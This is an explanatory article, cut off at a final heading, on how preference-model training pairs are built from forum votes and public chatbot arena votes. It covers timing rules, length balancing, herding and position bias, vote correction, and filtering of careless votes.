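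Accepting an answer raises its score about as much as doubling its votes would. If the asker had accepted the answer with 12 upvotes, it would have scored 5 and beaten the one with 18. When Wang and colleagues built the WorldPM pairs from Stack Exchange, they counted acceptance as a single extra upvote, which rarely changes the order of two popular answers. One argument for the larger bonus is that the asker can often test the answer. But acceptance is one person's opinion, and an asker may accept the first answer that works before a better one arrives.

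For Reddit, Askell and colleagues took two chains of comments that differed only in the last comment and labelled the one with more upvotes as better. A pair could therefore compare replies deep inside a conversation, whereas SHP uses only direct replies to the post. Askell and colleagues filtered out deleted comments and bots, and used only the subreddits they believed had the best data. Their list is much broader than SHP's and includes r/Showerthoughts, r/gaming and r/malefashionadvice. They left out r/AmItheAsshole, where people ask strangers to judge their conduct, because one of their tests used material from it.

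They also tried pairs that need no second vote count, keeping the better Reddit comment and replacing the worse one with text from a language model. Pre-training on these pairs helped more than pre-training on the original ones when the final test also contained machine-written text. A preference model might do well on such pairs just by learning to tell human writing from a machine's, and the best language models of 2021 wrote far worse than today's, so the result may not carry over.

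*StackExchange Paired*, a widely downloaded dataset on the AI platform Hugging Face, also relies on scores alone. It matches higher-rated answers with lower-rated ones, takes at most ten pairs per question and contains more than 10 million pairs. In its tutorial *Using LLaMA models with TRL*, Hugging Face trained a reward model on 100,000 Stack Exchange pairs and held back 50,000 for testing.

Ignoring posting times lets a dataset builder discard far fewer pairs. Wang and colleagues found that most Stack Exchange questions have only one answer, so a strict timing rule would leave many of the rest with no pair. WorldPM's results show that pairs without a stated timing rule can still train a useful preference model, but the Qwen team didn't try the rule, so the results don't show whether it would help.

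### Recipes that use posting times differently

DialogRPT, a family of ranking models from Gao and colleagues, uses posting times differently. Its training pairs consist of replies to the same message posted within an hour of each other. Either the earlier or the later reply can be preferred, provided that its lead passes a threshold. In the invented thread, this leaves two possible pairs, 55 over 12 and 40 over 12, and excludes 55 over 40 because those comments are 65 minutes apart. SHP drops 40 over 12 because the earlier comment is ahead, but DialogRPT can accept it because the comments are only 20 minutes apart.

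With a time window, the chosen response can be either the earlier or the later one, so the pairs avoid teaching a model to favour late replies. But the effect of a fixed one-hour window depends on how busy the thread is. Almost nobody may visit a quiet post in that hour, while a 20-minute head start on a busy one could be worth hundreds of votes.

Gao and colleagues collected 133 million pairs from Reddit comments of 2011 and 2012, but only about 41 million of them are based on votes. Another 47 million are based on how many direct replies a comment received or how long the conversation after it lasted, and the rest train a model to tell real replies from random or machine-written ones. Votes and reply counts measure rather different things, with a rank correlation of only 0.35. Readers often upvote a useful link without replying to it, while a provocative question gets replies without many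 upvotes. Votes are therefore the better choice for a dataset meant to show what people like.

In *COMPO*, Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) adopted SHP's timing rule for ComPRed, a dataset for studying how preferences differ between communities. They required a score ratio of at least 2 and no more than five pairs per thread, both of which Stanford had only suggested. They also dropped pairs in which one comment had more than five times as many sentences as the other. Only the pair 55 over 12 would survive from the invented thread, assuming the comments were of similar length.

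ComPRed uses some filters that SHP lacks. Kumar and colleagues removed edited comments and comments from original posters, and used a classifier to check that each post was a question. They also removed text that wasn't in English or that contained links, images or the word "Reddit". They still had 1.37 million training pairs from 187 subreddits, because they worked from an archive of Reddit instead of searching for posts through its interface. Just over half of the pairs come from the 37 subreddits about gender and sexuality, so a builder who wants a balanced sample would have to draw fewer from that group.

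### Stories and the problem of length

In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to fiction from r/WritingPrompts, where one person posts an idea for a story and others write it. They kept stories of at least 50 words and at most 2,048 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), with at least 10 upvotes each. In each pair, the later story had to lead by at least 25% of its own upvotes, which means it needed at least 1.33 times as many as the earlier one. All three of SHP's pairs from the invented thread would pass.

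The longer story won in 65.25% of the resulting pairs, so a preference model could be right almost two times in three just by picking the longer text. To prevent this, Fein and colleagues sorted the pairs into 100 groups by difference in length and deleted pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often at each length difference. For example, if the longer story won 300 pairs with a difference of about 200 words and the shorter story won only 180, they would delete 120 of the 300. This removed the shortcut while keeping both long and short stories in the data, and left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing. Researchers still use the test pairs, for example in *EnGRICH* (2026), a paper on training AI judges with written human criticism.

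Balancing by length may also remove some real preference. Wang and colleagues found a weak link between length and upvotes on Stack Exchange but did not correct for it, arguing that a longer answer often reflects more effort and may be better as a result. That seems reasonable for technical answers, where a missing step can make the answer useless. Leaving the link uncorrected is riskier if the preference model will later train a generator, because a generator can add words far more easily than it can improve quality.

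Fein and colleagues also ran one of the few direct tests of these filters. They trained 1-billion-parameter preference models on less carefully selected versions of the data and measured how often each model agreed with the votes in LitBench's test set.

| Training data | Pairs | Accuracy where it levelled off |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum upvotes and a minimum lead, no timing rule | 395,000 | 65% |
| Timing rule and a minimum lead, no length balancing | 1.03 million | 70% |

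Training on the much smaller balanced set gave higher accuracy than either alternative. The model trained without length balancing strongly preferred the longer story in most pairs.

This evidence for both filters is weaker than it looks because the test is partly circular. Fein and colleagues built the test set with the same timing rule and length balancing as the final training set, which gave the model trained on that set an advantage. A model that scores long stories higher is bound to do badly on a test where length doesn't predict readers' choices, even if readers do like long stories. The two looser versions also differ in more than one respect, because only the smaller one had a minimum number of upvotes. A fairer test would show both stories to new readers at the same time and ask which they prefer.

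The recipes differ mainly in how they treat time and how large a lead they require. The last column below shows how many pairs each recipe could produce from the invented thread.

| Dataset | Timing rule | Smallest lead | Limit per post | Eligible pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP, from Stanford | Later comment must win | Any | 50 comments | 3 |
| ComPRed, from Kumar and colleagues | Later comment must win | Ratio of 2 | 5 pairs | 1 |
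| LitBench, from Fein and colleagues | Later story must win | 25% of the winner's votes | None stated | 3 |
| DialogRPT, from Gao and colleagues | Posted within an hour | A set threshold | None stated | At most 2 |
| Stack Exchange pairs, from Askell and colleagues | None | Different rounded scores | 1 pair | 5 |
| Reddit pairs, from Askell and colleagues | None | Any | 1 pair | 6 |
| *StackExchange Paired* | None | Any | 10 pairs | Up to 6 |
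| WorldPM, from Wang and colleagues | None stated | Any | None stated | 6 |

### Whether a bigger lead makes a better pair

A comment that beats another by 55 to 12 seems to be a safer training example than one that wins by 18 to 12, and a Stanford experiment provides some support for this. Researchers trained FLAN-T5-xl, a 3-billion-parameter model from Google, on pairs from r/askculinary, then trained it again using only pairs with a score ratio of at least 2 and at most five pairs from each post. The model trained on less data was more accurate on test pairs with ratios below 3.5, including close contests, and did no worse on the rest.

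Wang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They grouped Stack Exchange pairs by the difference between the two scores, trained a model on each group, and tested the models on the five benchmarks they had used to compare forums.

| Difference in score | PPE-Human | PPE-Objective | RMB | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 63.1 | 59.4 | 73.8 | 79.9 | 75.2 | 70.3 |
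| 3–5 | 62.6 | 59.5 | 76.7 | 84.2 | 73.6 | 71.3 |
| 6–10 | 62.3 | 59.3 | 76.1 | 85.5 | 73.2 | 71.3 |
| 11 or more | 62.5 | 60.5 | 74.2 | 85.2 | 71.1 | 70.7 |

The team concluded that the size of the lead makes no real difference. The four average scores support this, since they all lie within about one point of each other. Scores on the individual benchmarks varied more. Between the groups with the smallest and largest leads, the RewardBench score rose by 5.3 points and the RM-Bench score fell by 4.1. With one result per group, it is hard to say whether these differences would hold if the team repeated the training.

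The two tests differ in so many ways that both results could be right. First, Stanford measured the lead as a ratio, while the Qwen team measured it as a difference. A pair scored 55 and 40 has a difference of 15, which puts it in the Qwen team's widest group, but its ratio of 1.4 fails Stanford's cut-off. Most Stack Exchange answers have fewer than ten upvotes, so the Qwen team's narrowest group, with differences of 1 or 2, must include many pairs such as 2 against 1, whose ratio of 2 is not close by Stanford's measure.

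The reliability of a lead also depends on how many people voted, so neither measure is quite what a builder needs. One record in SHP-2 comes from a question on Academia Stack Exchange about what to tell an author who asks whether you reviewed their paper. One answer beat another by 5 to 2, a ratio of 2.5. If readers had no preference and each of those seven votes was equally likely to go to either answer, a split at least that uneven would still happen 45% of the time. For scores of 55 and 40, the figure is about 15%. A minimum ratio of 2 keeps the 5-to-2 pair and discards the 55-to-40 pair, which is more reliable. This calculation ignores downvotes and assumes that people vote independently, which they don't always do on a public forum, but it shows why a minimum number of votes is useful alongside a minimum ratio.

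The tests also had different goals, since only Stanford's measured how well a model predicted votes in the forum that supplied its training pairs. Learning one forum's preferences in detail may make a model less accurate on other tasks. Askell and colleagues found evidence of this when they replaced each ranked forum pair with simpler examples that only marked one text as good and the other as bad. After further training on 500 pairs from a new task, models that had started with the simpler examples were about 5 percentage points more accurate than those that had started with the ranked pairs. They suspect that a model has to unlearn a forum's detailed ranking before it can learn a new one.

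Timing may also matter. SHP contains only pairs in which the later comment won, so a large ratio there is hard to attribute to exposure. The Qwen team describes no such rule, and some of the largest leads in its data may belong to answers posted years before the ones they beat. If so, choosing pairs with larger leads would remove some random noise but add more pairs decided by exposure, and the two effects could cancel out.

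Stanford's better model also had both a minimum ratio and a limit of five pairs per post, so the improvement may have come partly from the limit, which stops a model from memorising the comments in a few large threads. Training one model with only the ratio and another with only the limit would separate the effects.

A team predicting votes in a particular forum has good reason to try a minimum ratio and a limit on pairs per post. For a general preference model, the Qwen team's results suggest that discarding close pairs gains little and shrinks the dataset. SHP suits both purposes because Stanford released the close pairs with their scores, so users can choose their own cut-off. ComPRed doesn't offer that choice because Kumar and colleagues removed every pair with a ratio below 2 before release.

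## Correcting votes for timing, position and imitation

A comment's score depends partly on what readers think of it and partly on how they came across it. Time on display, position and herding can all distort the score. *Position bias* is the extra votes a comment gets for appearing higher up, where readers pay more attention. *Herding*, in which readers imitate earlier votes, can push a visible score further in the direction it is already going.

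Exposure can strongly affect votes. *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* (Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram, 2019) describes a study in which Reddit users overlooked 52% of the site's most popular links the first time someone submitted them.

The effects of rank and herding are hard to separate on a forum that sorts by score. An upvote on Stack Exchange raises the score the next reader sees and may also move the answer up the page. If the answer then gets another upvote, the reason could be the higher score, the better position or the answer's quality.

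Dev and colleagues tried to separate these causes in Stack Exchange's records with a method called instrumental variables. To isolate one influence on votes, such as an author's reputation, they looked for something that changes the reputation but doesn't otherwise affect votes for a new answer. One candidate was the number of views on questions the author had answered before. Someone who happened to answer popular questions will have a higher reputation than an equally good author who answered obscure ones, so comparing them helps to estimate the effect of reputation alone.

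Ordinary regression understated the effect of an answer's initial position by a factor of up to 1.9 and overstated the effect of early votes by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3. A dataset builder who relied on it would therefore correct too little for position and too much for herding. Authors' gold badges also attracted votes, so removing usernames from a dataset doesn't remove the influence of reputation from its labels.

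### Randomised tests of herding

A comment with many early upvotes may get more later because it is good. To rule out this explanation, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, randomly started new comments on a news-sharing site with an upvote, a downvote or no vote over five months. The experiment covered 101,281 comments, according to MIT News, which reports that the researchers could not name the site for legal reasons. Readers viewed the comments more than 10 million times and rated them 308,515 times, according to Gizmodo's *How Upvote/Downvote Sites like Reddit Breed Irrational Herd Behavior*.

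A single artificial upvote made the next viewer 32% more likely to upvote the comment, and raised its final rating by 25% on average. An artificial downvote attracted more downvotes, but other people corrected it with enough extra upvotes that the final rating hardly changed. The site sorted comments by age instead of score, so the artificial upvote could not have raised the rating by moving the comment up the page.

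An early vote could raise the final rating by changing people's opinions or by attracting a different set of voters. *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, Taylor's (2013) summary of the work, reports little evidence that different kinds of people voted, but good evidence that the same kinds of people became more likely to upvote. Herding appeared in comments on politics, business, and culture and society, but not in those on economics, IT or general news.

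The sociologist Duncan Watts asked whether the upward bias was specific to that site. An experiment on Reddit suggests that it partly was. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, gave random votes to posts and comments, waited four days and recorded the final scores without their own votes.

| Experiment | Items | Average effect of one upvote | Average effect of one downvote |
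|---|---|---|---|
| Comments on the unnamed site | 101,281 | +25% | No lasting effect |
| Reddit posts | 93,019 | +11% | −5% |
| Reddit comments | 96,486 | No significant change | −37% |

Reddit's page design probably explains much of the difference. Reddit sorts comments by votes and shows only the top 200 by default, so in a large thread a single downvote can push a new comment out of sight. The Reddit figures therefore combine herding with the effect of rank. The averages are also unstable, because most comments got no votes and a few got thousands. When Glenski and Weninger compared the whole distribution of scores instead of the averages, they did find a difference for upvoted comments.

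### What SHP's timing rule repairs

SHP's rule that the later comment must win corrects for time on display, but not for rank or herding. A late comment that gets a few quick upvotes can rise to the top of the page, where more people see both it and its high score, and its whole lead then counts in SHP as a preference for the text. The two raspberry replies appeared only two seconds apart, so age needs almost no correction, but rank and herding may still explain some of the gap between their scores of 340 and 166.

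A stray early downvote on the earlier comment can also produce a false label. Suppose two equally good comments would both have finished on 40 points, but the earlier one gets a stray downvote within minutes. If it lost the average 37%, it would finish on about 25. SHP would then record the later comment as preferred, with a score ratio of 1.6. A minimum ratio of 2 would exclude this pair, though in some threads one early vote will change the final score by much more than the average.

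Stanford warns in SHP's documentation that, because of herding, the labels may differ from what readers would choose if they voted independently, and that a model trained on them may not work well where people vote without seeing a score. Dev and colleagues describe a game called GuessTheKarma, in which players chose between images in 400 pairs without seeing their Reddit scores or rankings. The scores predicted the players' choices poorly. This result may not hold for text, and the game didn't use SHP's timing rule.

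### Adjusting each vote for its context

A builder who knows the order in which votes arrived can do more than compare final scores. Liu, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms*, developed a method, CVA for short, that estimates how people would have voted on an answer if it had appeared in other positions and with other scores. It starts from a formula for the chance that a vote is an upvote:

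$$P(\text{upvote}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(q + \lambda R + \nu L + \frac{\beta}{1+D}\right)}}$$

- $q$ is the answer's quality, which the method has to estimate.
- $R$ is the share of upvotes among the votes so far, and $\lambda$ is the strength of its influence on voters.
- $L$ is the answer's length relative to the other answers, and $\nu$ is the effect of length under that question.
- $D$ is the answer's rank on the page, where 1 is the top, and $\beta$ is the effect of rank.

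When the quality and the other terms are 0 and $\beta$ is 1, only rank affects the chance of an upvote. The rank term is 1/2 at rank 1, which gives a chance of 0.62, and 1/5 at rank 4, which gives 0.55. An answer in fourth place would need a quality of 0.3 to have the same chance as an answer of quality 0 in first place.

The next step is to fit the formula to the voting record. This requires knowing, for every vote, which answer received it, whether it was up or down, and what the page looked like when it was cast. Fitting produces one $\lambda$ and one $\beta$ for the whole community, one $\nu$ for each question, and a quality score for each answer. A penalty on large values stops an answer with two upvotes and no downvotes from getting an enormous score.

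The method then calculates the chance of an upvote each answer would have had at many combinations of rank and earlier votes, and averages these chances, weighting each combination by how often it occurs across the community. Suppose two answers both have a quality of 0, but one was always ranked first and the other always fourth. With the values above, voters would upvote them 62% and 55% of the time, respectively. If first and fourth were the only ranks and equally common, both answers would get the same average, 59%. Adding these averages over the steps of the voting record gives each answer a corrected total, which a builder could use instead of the net score when forming pairs.

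Liu and colleagues checked the method on small invented cases. In one, two answers each got three upvotes, one at rank 1 and the other at rank 2. The method gave the answer at rank 2 a slightly higher quality score (0.486 against 0.466) because upvotes are harder to get at lower ranks. In another case, one answer got three upvotes followed by three downvotes, while the other got the same votes in alternation. Both had a net score of 0, but the method gave the first answer a lower quality score (−0.146 against −0.118) because its downvotes went against a clear majority.

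They also report that when both answers get three downvotes, the one lower on the page is rated worse. This result doesn't hold in most real communities. Fitting the formula to downvotes alone makes $\beta$ negative. Where $\beta$ is positive, a downvote at the top of the page is more surprising than one lower down, so it counts more against the answer.

### Tests of the correction

Liu and colleagues first tested CVA on simulated votes for invented answers of known quality, matching the size and activity of real Stack Exchange communities. They compared each method's ranking with the true order using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. For the politics community, ranking by net score had a tau of 0.38, and CVA had 0.49. If there were no ties, net score put about 69% of pairs in the right order and CVA about 74%. However, the simulated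 voters followed CVA's own formula, so the test shows only that the method works if people vote that way.

The quality of real answers is unknown, so Liu and colleagues used two substitutes for it. OpenAI's model GPT-4o scored how positive the comments under an answer were and how helpful the answer itself was. The table shows the average tau for four of the communities.

| Community | Comments, net score | Comments, CVA | Helpfulness, net score | Helpfulness, CVA |
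|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Ask Ubuntu | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| MathOverflow | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Code Golf Meta | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

CVA did much better than net scores on politics and Ask Ubuntu, only a little better on MathOverflow, and worse on Code Golf Meta, where members discuss how to run a site for programming puzzles. CVA's ranking had a higher tau than net scores in 81% of the 120 largest communities when GPT-4o judged helpfulness, and in 79% when GPT-4o scored the comments. CVA also beat an earlier method that corrects for herding but not for rank in about three-quarters of the communities.

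These results are encouraging, but the two measures overlap, so they are weaker evidence than two separate confirmations would be. GPT-4o received up to four comments with each answer, along with instructions to consider them when judging helpfulness. No human experts graded the answers. With a tau of 0.26, CVA and GPT-4o ordered only about 63% of pairs the same way, though some of the disagreement may come from GPT-4o's mistakes rather than from the votes. Liu and colleagues did not train a preference model on the corrected rankings, so whether the correction improves one is untested.

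The method also relies on the strong assumption that an answer's length is the only outside factor influencing both its earlier votes or rank and the next vote. An author's reputation breaks this assumption. If gold badges attract votes from the start, they raise an answer's early score and influence later voters too, and CVA may count their effect as quality. Liu and colleagues say the method could include reputation, but they didn't add it.

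The formula also leaves out people who read an answer but didn't vote. Stack Exchange doesn't record them, so CVA can't distinguish an answer that a thousand people read without voting from one that nobody saw.

The biggest practical obstacle to using CVA is that it requires a history of votes in order. Liu and colleagues could reconstruct one because Stack Exchange publishes dated voting records. They kept only questions with at least five answers besides the accepted one, which excludes most of the archive. Like most released forum datasets, SHP contains only each comment's final score and posting time, so nobody can apply CVA to it. A team collecting new Reddit data could build a rough history by saving each thread's scores and comment order every few minutes, but that takes many more requests than downloading the finished thread.

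A builder would also have to fit the correction separately for each community. Liu and colleagues found that voters on mathematics sites tended to follow the majority but were less sensitive to rank, whereas voters on politics and philosophy sites showed the opposite pattern.

### What a corrected vote still measures

Even a perfect correction would show only how readers vote without the influence of timing, position and imitation. They may still upvote an answer because it is funny, they agree with it or it looks like a lot of work. The raspberry dye reply could have earned its 166 points for charm anywhere on the page. *The Language of Approval* (2025) treats Reddit scores as a sign of a community's approval, not a guarantee of accuracy or quality.

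*Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (2025) surveyed Reddit users, who said they were likely to upvote 83.0% of the viewpoints they shared and 65.4% of those they didn't. The real gap could be wider, because people may be less open-minded when they vote than they say they are. The gap matters most in subreddits such as r/changemyview, where the responses are arguments about opinions. CVA would count the effect of agreement as quality because that effect doesn't depend on rank or earlier votes.

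Voters can also miss faults they don't know how to look for. *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?* (2019) examined Stack Overflow answers with security-related code. Insecure answers had higher scores than secure ones, and 239 of the 536 accepted answers (45%) were insecure. Insecure answers also had more views, which may explain part of the difference in scores. But someone who copies code can quickly see that it runs and still not notice a security hole for years. Correcting votes for rank won't remove this error if most voters can't recognise the fault.

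Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) made the most direct comparison between votes and expert judgment, in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*. They hired specialists in seven fields to choose between a highly upvoted Reddit answer and one with fewer upvotes. Averaged over the fields, the experts preferred the more upvoted answer 62.4% of the time. They did so 80% of the time in history and 77% in biology, but only 50% in physics and 40% in technology. The samples for each field are tiny, and the technology figure comes from one expert who judged ten pairs. The researchers also didn't control for when the answers were posted, so some of the disagreement may arise because more people saw one answer than the other.

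Experts often disagreed with each other, so no one should expect 100% agreement. Agreement was strongest in history and weakest in economics. The experts also preferred answers from GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to highly upvoted human answers 61.8% of the time, so a high score doesn't mean an answer is hard to improve on.

Xu and colleagues compared the experts' explanations with those of crowdworkers in an earlier OpenAI project. In 50 explanations from each group, experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and crowdworkers 20 times. Completeness decided the choice twice as often for experts as for crowdworkers, who gave more weight to brevity and specific details. Both groups valued answers that were easy to follow. The crowdworkers judged different questions and were not Reddit voters, but forum readers without specialist knowledge probably have the same difficulty checking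 facts.

Expert judgements are slow to collect but not especially expensive in small numbers. Xu and colleagues paid experts $3.25 per question, and each question took them 15 to 30 minutes. At that rate, one expert judgement on each of 500 pairs from a forum would cost about $1,600 and would be enough to estimate how often that forum's votes agree with experts, to within about 4 percentage points.

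## Collecting public votes on answers written by models

Forum readers can see how others have voted, and they pay most attention to whatever is at the top of the page. An arena operator avoids much of this by showing each voter two answers to one prompt, without scores or authors' names. But the operator also has to choose which models to compare and which votes to keep, and those choices can distort the data in new ways.

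### One vote, from prompt to reveal

Suppose a visitor to Chatbot Arena types in the raspberry question from r/askculinary. The site picks two models and shows their answers side by side, labelled Model A and Model B. The visitor can vote at once or continue the conversation with both models. The voting options are A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that the site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

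Chiang and colleagues offered no ready-made prompts, so that visitors would ask about things they cared about. Visitors use strong models for free and, in return, accept terms that let the site release their conversations. The average conversation had 1.3 turns, so most people must have voted after one answer from each model.

Hiding the models' names keeps some visitors from voting for a famous model because of its name, unless an answer reveals which model wrote it. Chiang and colleagues searched for words such as "Claude" and "OpenAI" and discarded any conversation that contained them. This filter removes conversations in which visitors ask the models to identify themselves, but it also removes sincere questions about AI companies. It doesn't remove votes from visitors who recognise a favourite chatbot by its style.

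To check the quality of the votes, Chiang and colleagues had graduate students judge 160 battles (the site's word for comparisons) for each of two pairs of models. The students didn't know which model had written which answer, and spent three to five minutes on each battle, looking up facts. Visitors agreed with individual students 73% to 83% of the time, while the students agreed with each other 79% of the time for one pair of models and 90% for the other. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to visitors making mistakes or missing factual errors.

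These figures are well above the 62.4% agreement between Reddit votes and experts, but the comparison favors the arena because every battle in its check paired GPT-4-Turbo, then the strongest model on the site, with a clearly weaker one. Agreement would probably be lower for two equally good models.

### How the site pairs models

Fifty models make 1,225 possible pairs, so an arena can't collect many votes on each. Chiang and colleagues devised a rule that favours the pairs about which another vote would reveal most:

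$$P(\text{pair}) \propto \sqrt{\frac{v}{n}} - \sqrt{\frac{v}{n+1}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of votes the pair already has and $v$ measures how much the estimate of its win rate varies. The formula gives how much one more vote would narrow the error margin. If two pairs have the same $v$, one with 100 votes is about eight times as likely to be chosen as one with 400.

In a simulation based on real votes, choosing pairs at random took 54% more votes than this rule to estimate the win rates between models to a given precision, but only 5% more to estimate each model's overall score. The rule therefore helps most when an operator wants to compare particular models directly.

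Uneven sampling could distort the scores, so the site gives more weight to votes on rarely drawn pairs. A vote on a pair with a 1% chance of appearing counts four times as much as a vote on a pair with a 4% chance.

The site, then called LMArena, later used simpler sampling rules. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025) gave a new model a weight of 5 until it had 3,000 votes and 1 after that, while the ten best models had a weight of 3. Under the April 2026 policy (Arena, 2026), the site typically samples public models uniformly but samples new and leading ones more often. Every battle includes at least one publicly available model.

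Reweighting corrects the leaderboard but doesn't change the pairs, so a model trained on the raw pairs still gets more answers from new and leading models than from the rest. This may help a preference model that will judge recent chatbots, but the pairs are a poor sample of machine-written text in general.

### Follow-up votes

In July 2025 LMArena released 140,000 conversations with votes from the previous three months. According to *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026), they cover 53 models. The conversations are in over 100 languages. Slightly more than half are in English, compared with 77% in the data that Chiang and colleagues described in early 2024.

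Partway through the collection period, LMArena launched an interface that let visitors ask a follow-up question after voting. The site draws two new models for the next round and gives both the winning answer as part of the conversation. If the visitor chose "tie" or "both are bad", each new model receives the previous answer from its own side of the screen.

Suppose that the left-hand model answers the raspberry question by recommending an enzyme and the right-hand model recommends a sieve. If the enzyme answer wins and the visitor asks, "How long will that take?", both new models explain how long to soak the fruit. If the vote is a tie, the left-hand model continues a conversation about enzymes and the right-hand model continues one about sieves. Their answers don't form a true preference pair because they respond to different conversations, and the visitor may prefer one just because its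 method is quicker.

About 70% of the votes are first votes, and the rest come from later rounds. LMArena counts them all on its leaderboard. It compared scores based on first votes with scores based on all votes, and found that including the later votes lowered the scores of every Gemini model, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, and raised the scores of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick.

One reason may be that models do worse when continuing from another model's answer than from one like their own. LMArena tested this on Gemini models by looking only at rounds in which the previous winner was also a Gemini model. In those rounds, Gemini 2.5 Pro's results fell much less between the first and second votes, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell less still. The same test on OpenAI's models gave mixed results. Visitors who ask a follow-up question may also have different preferences than those who leave after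 one vote, which could shift the scores even if the earlier answers had no effect.

The simplest remedy is to keep only first votes. This also stops a few persistent visitors from dominating the data (one session had at least 118 votes). But it discards much of the evidence about longer conversations, which make up a large part of chatbot use. A less drastic option is to also keep later votes when both models received the same history.

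Arena found similar effects when it began turning 10% of ordinary chats with one model into battles in March 2026. It started counting the votes in May, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. These battles have longer and harder prompts and more coding. Their votes also favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier turns.

Arena corrected the scores by adding a term for each bias to the Bradley–Terry model. One way to write the result is

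$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B + b + cs)}}$$

where $b$ is the advantage of being on the left, $c$ is the advantage of sharing a company with the earlier turns, and $s$ is 1 if only A has that advantage, −1 if only B has it, and 0 otherwise. If $b$ were 0.1 and the models were equally good, the left-hand answer would win 52.5% of the time. Style control uses the same technique to separate out length and formatting. The correction applies to the models' scores, so a label that the left-hand answer won only because of its position stays wrong in the dataset.

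### compar:IA and personal data

The French government's arena, compar:IA, works much like Chatbot Arena but is aimed at the general public. By February 2026 it had collected more than 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes, and about 89% of the data was in French. Termignon and colleagues offer suggested prompts for people who don't know what to ask, but visitors use them for less than 6% of queries. Visitors can react to individual messages as well as judge the whole conversation. When the site reveals which models answered, it also shows an estimate of how much energy each answer used.

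Because visitors don't need an account, compar:IA holds no list of their names or email addresses. But they can still type personal details into a prompt, such as a medical history or a job application with their address. A language model checks every conversation for such details before publication. If it finds any, Termignon and colleagues drop the whole conversation from the open dataset, along with its votes and reactions. This removes about 5% of conversations. Researchers can request access to the raw data, and anyone who spots a detail the model missed can report it through a public form.

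Masking the personal details would keep more data, but Termignon and colleagues worry that it could miss some details, change the meaning of the text or leave clues to the person's identity. Dropping the conversation is safer, but it probably removes more conversations on some topics than on others, because people are more likely to reveal personal information when they ask about their health or work than when they ask about photosynthesis. The published votes may therefore under-represent requests for personal advice.

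Licensing is a bigger obstacle for anyone who wants to train a generator. compar:IA publishes its data under an open licence, but people may use responses from proprietary models, and from some open-weight ones, only for analysis and evaluation. A developer has to check which model wrote each answer before training on a pair. The prompts are easier to reuse. For example, a developer could have a model with a suitable licence write new answers to them, though those answers would need new votes.

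### Volunteers who ranked several replies

In 2023, OpenAssistant's volunteers wrote messages, rated them, and ranked alternative replies from best to worst. The project stored each conversation as a tree in which one message could have several replies. Its data covers 35 languages, according to Chiang and colleagues.

A ranking yields more pairs than a single vote. Ranking three replies gives three pairs, and ranking five gives ten. Several people can also rank the same replies, which lets organisers see where they disagree, whereas an arena almost never collects a second vote on the same two answers.

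The organisers then had to merge the rankings. They used *ranked pairs*, a voting method that the economist Nicolaus Tideman devised. Suppose nine volunteers rank replies A, B and C:

| Volunteers | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 3 | B, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B |

The volunteers prefer B to C by 7 to 2, A to B by 6 to 3, and C to A by 5 to 4. These majorities form a circle, so no ranking can satisfy all of them. The method accepts the majorities in order of strength and skips any that contradicts those it has already accepted. It accepts B over C, then A over B, and skips C over A, so the final ranking is A, B, C.

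This is a reasonable way to choose an overall order, but it can produce misleading pairs. The merged ranking places A above C even though five of the nine volunteers preferred C. A builder who has the individual rankings can avoid this by taking a majority vote on each pair and recording the size of the majority.

### Filtering out weak votes

Arena visitors are free to vote without reading. Filters can remove some careless votes, though each one also removes some useful data.

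For *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) applied unusually strict filters to web-development votes from Arena. Visitors asked two anonymous models to build a website and voted for the one they preferred. Chi and colleagues kept a pair only if both sites built successfully and differed by at least 5% of their characters. They removed ties and votes from anyone who spent less than 60 seconds or more than 10 minutes using the sites. This left 6,858 pairs, of which they released 6,390.

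The time limits make sense for websites. A visitor has to click around to discover that a button doesn't work, so someone who votes after ten seconds has mostly judged the appearance. The upper limit probably removes people who left the page open, though it may also exclude the most thorough testers. A 60-second minimum would be too strict for text, since many people can read two short answers in less time.

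| Filter | Where it is in use | What it removes | What it may lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and company names | Chatbot Arena | Votes by people who know who wrote an answer | Honest questions about AI companies |
| Very common prompts | Chatbot Arena | Repeated greetings and test questions | Evidence of what people often ask |
| Ties | Arena web-development set | Pairs with no winner | Evidence that two answers are equally good |
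| Time spent | Arena web-development set | Hasty votes and, probably, abandoned sessions | Quick but sound judgements, and careful ones |
| Personal data | compar:IA | Conversations that could identify someone | Many questions about health and work |

When Arena released 33,000 conversations in 2023, it kept many offensive ones and labelled them so that researchers could study safety. It warned developers to filter the data before training a chatbot on it.

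An operator can also look for unreliable voters. Chiang and colleagues compared each vote with earlier votes on the same two models, A and B. If 10 of 100 earlier voters preferred B and the new voter does too, the vote gets a value of (1 + 10)/(1 + 100), or 0.11. A low value marks an unusual choice. One unusual choice is weak evidence that a voter is unreliable, so they combined the values for all of a person's votes and checked the total at five random points during that person's first 100 votes.

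They tested it on 25 people who had typed repetitive or meaningless prompts, such as "hi" a hundred times, and 25 ordinary users. A cautious setting caught 13 of the 25 suspicious users and wrongly flagged one ordinary user. A looser setting caught 21 but wrongly flagged eight, so using it would discard the votes of about a third of ordinary users.

### How few votes can change a ranking

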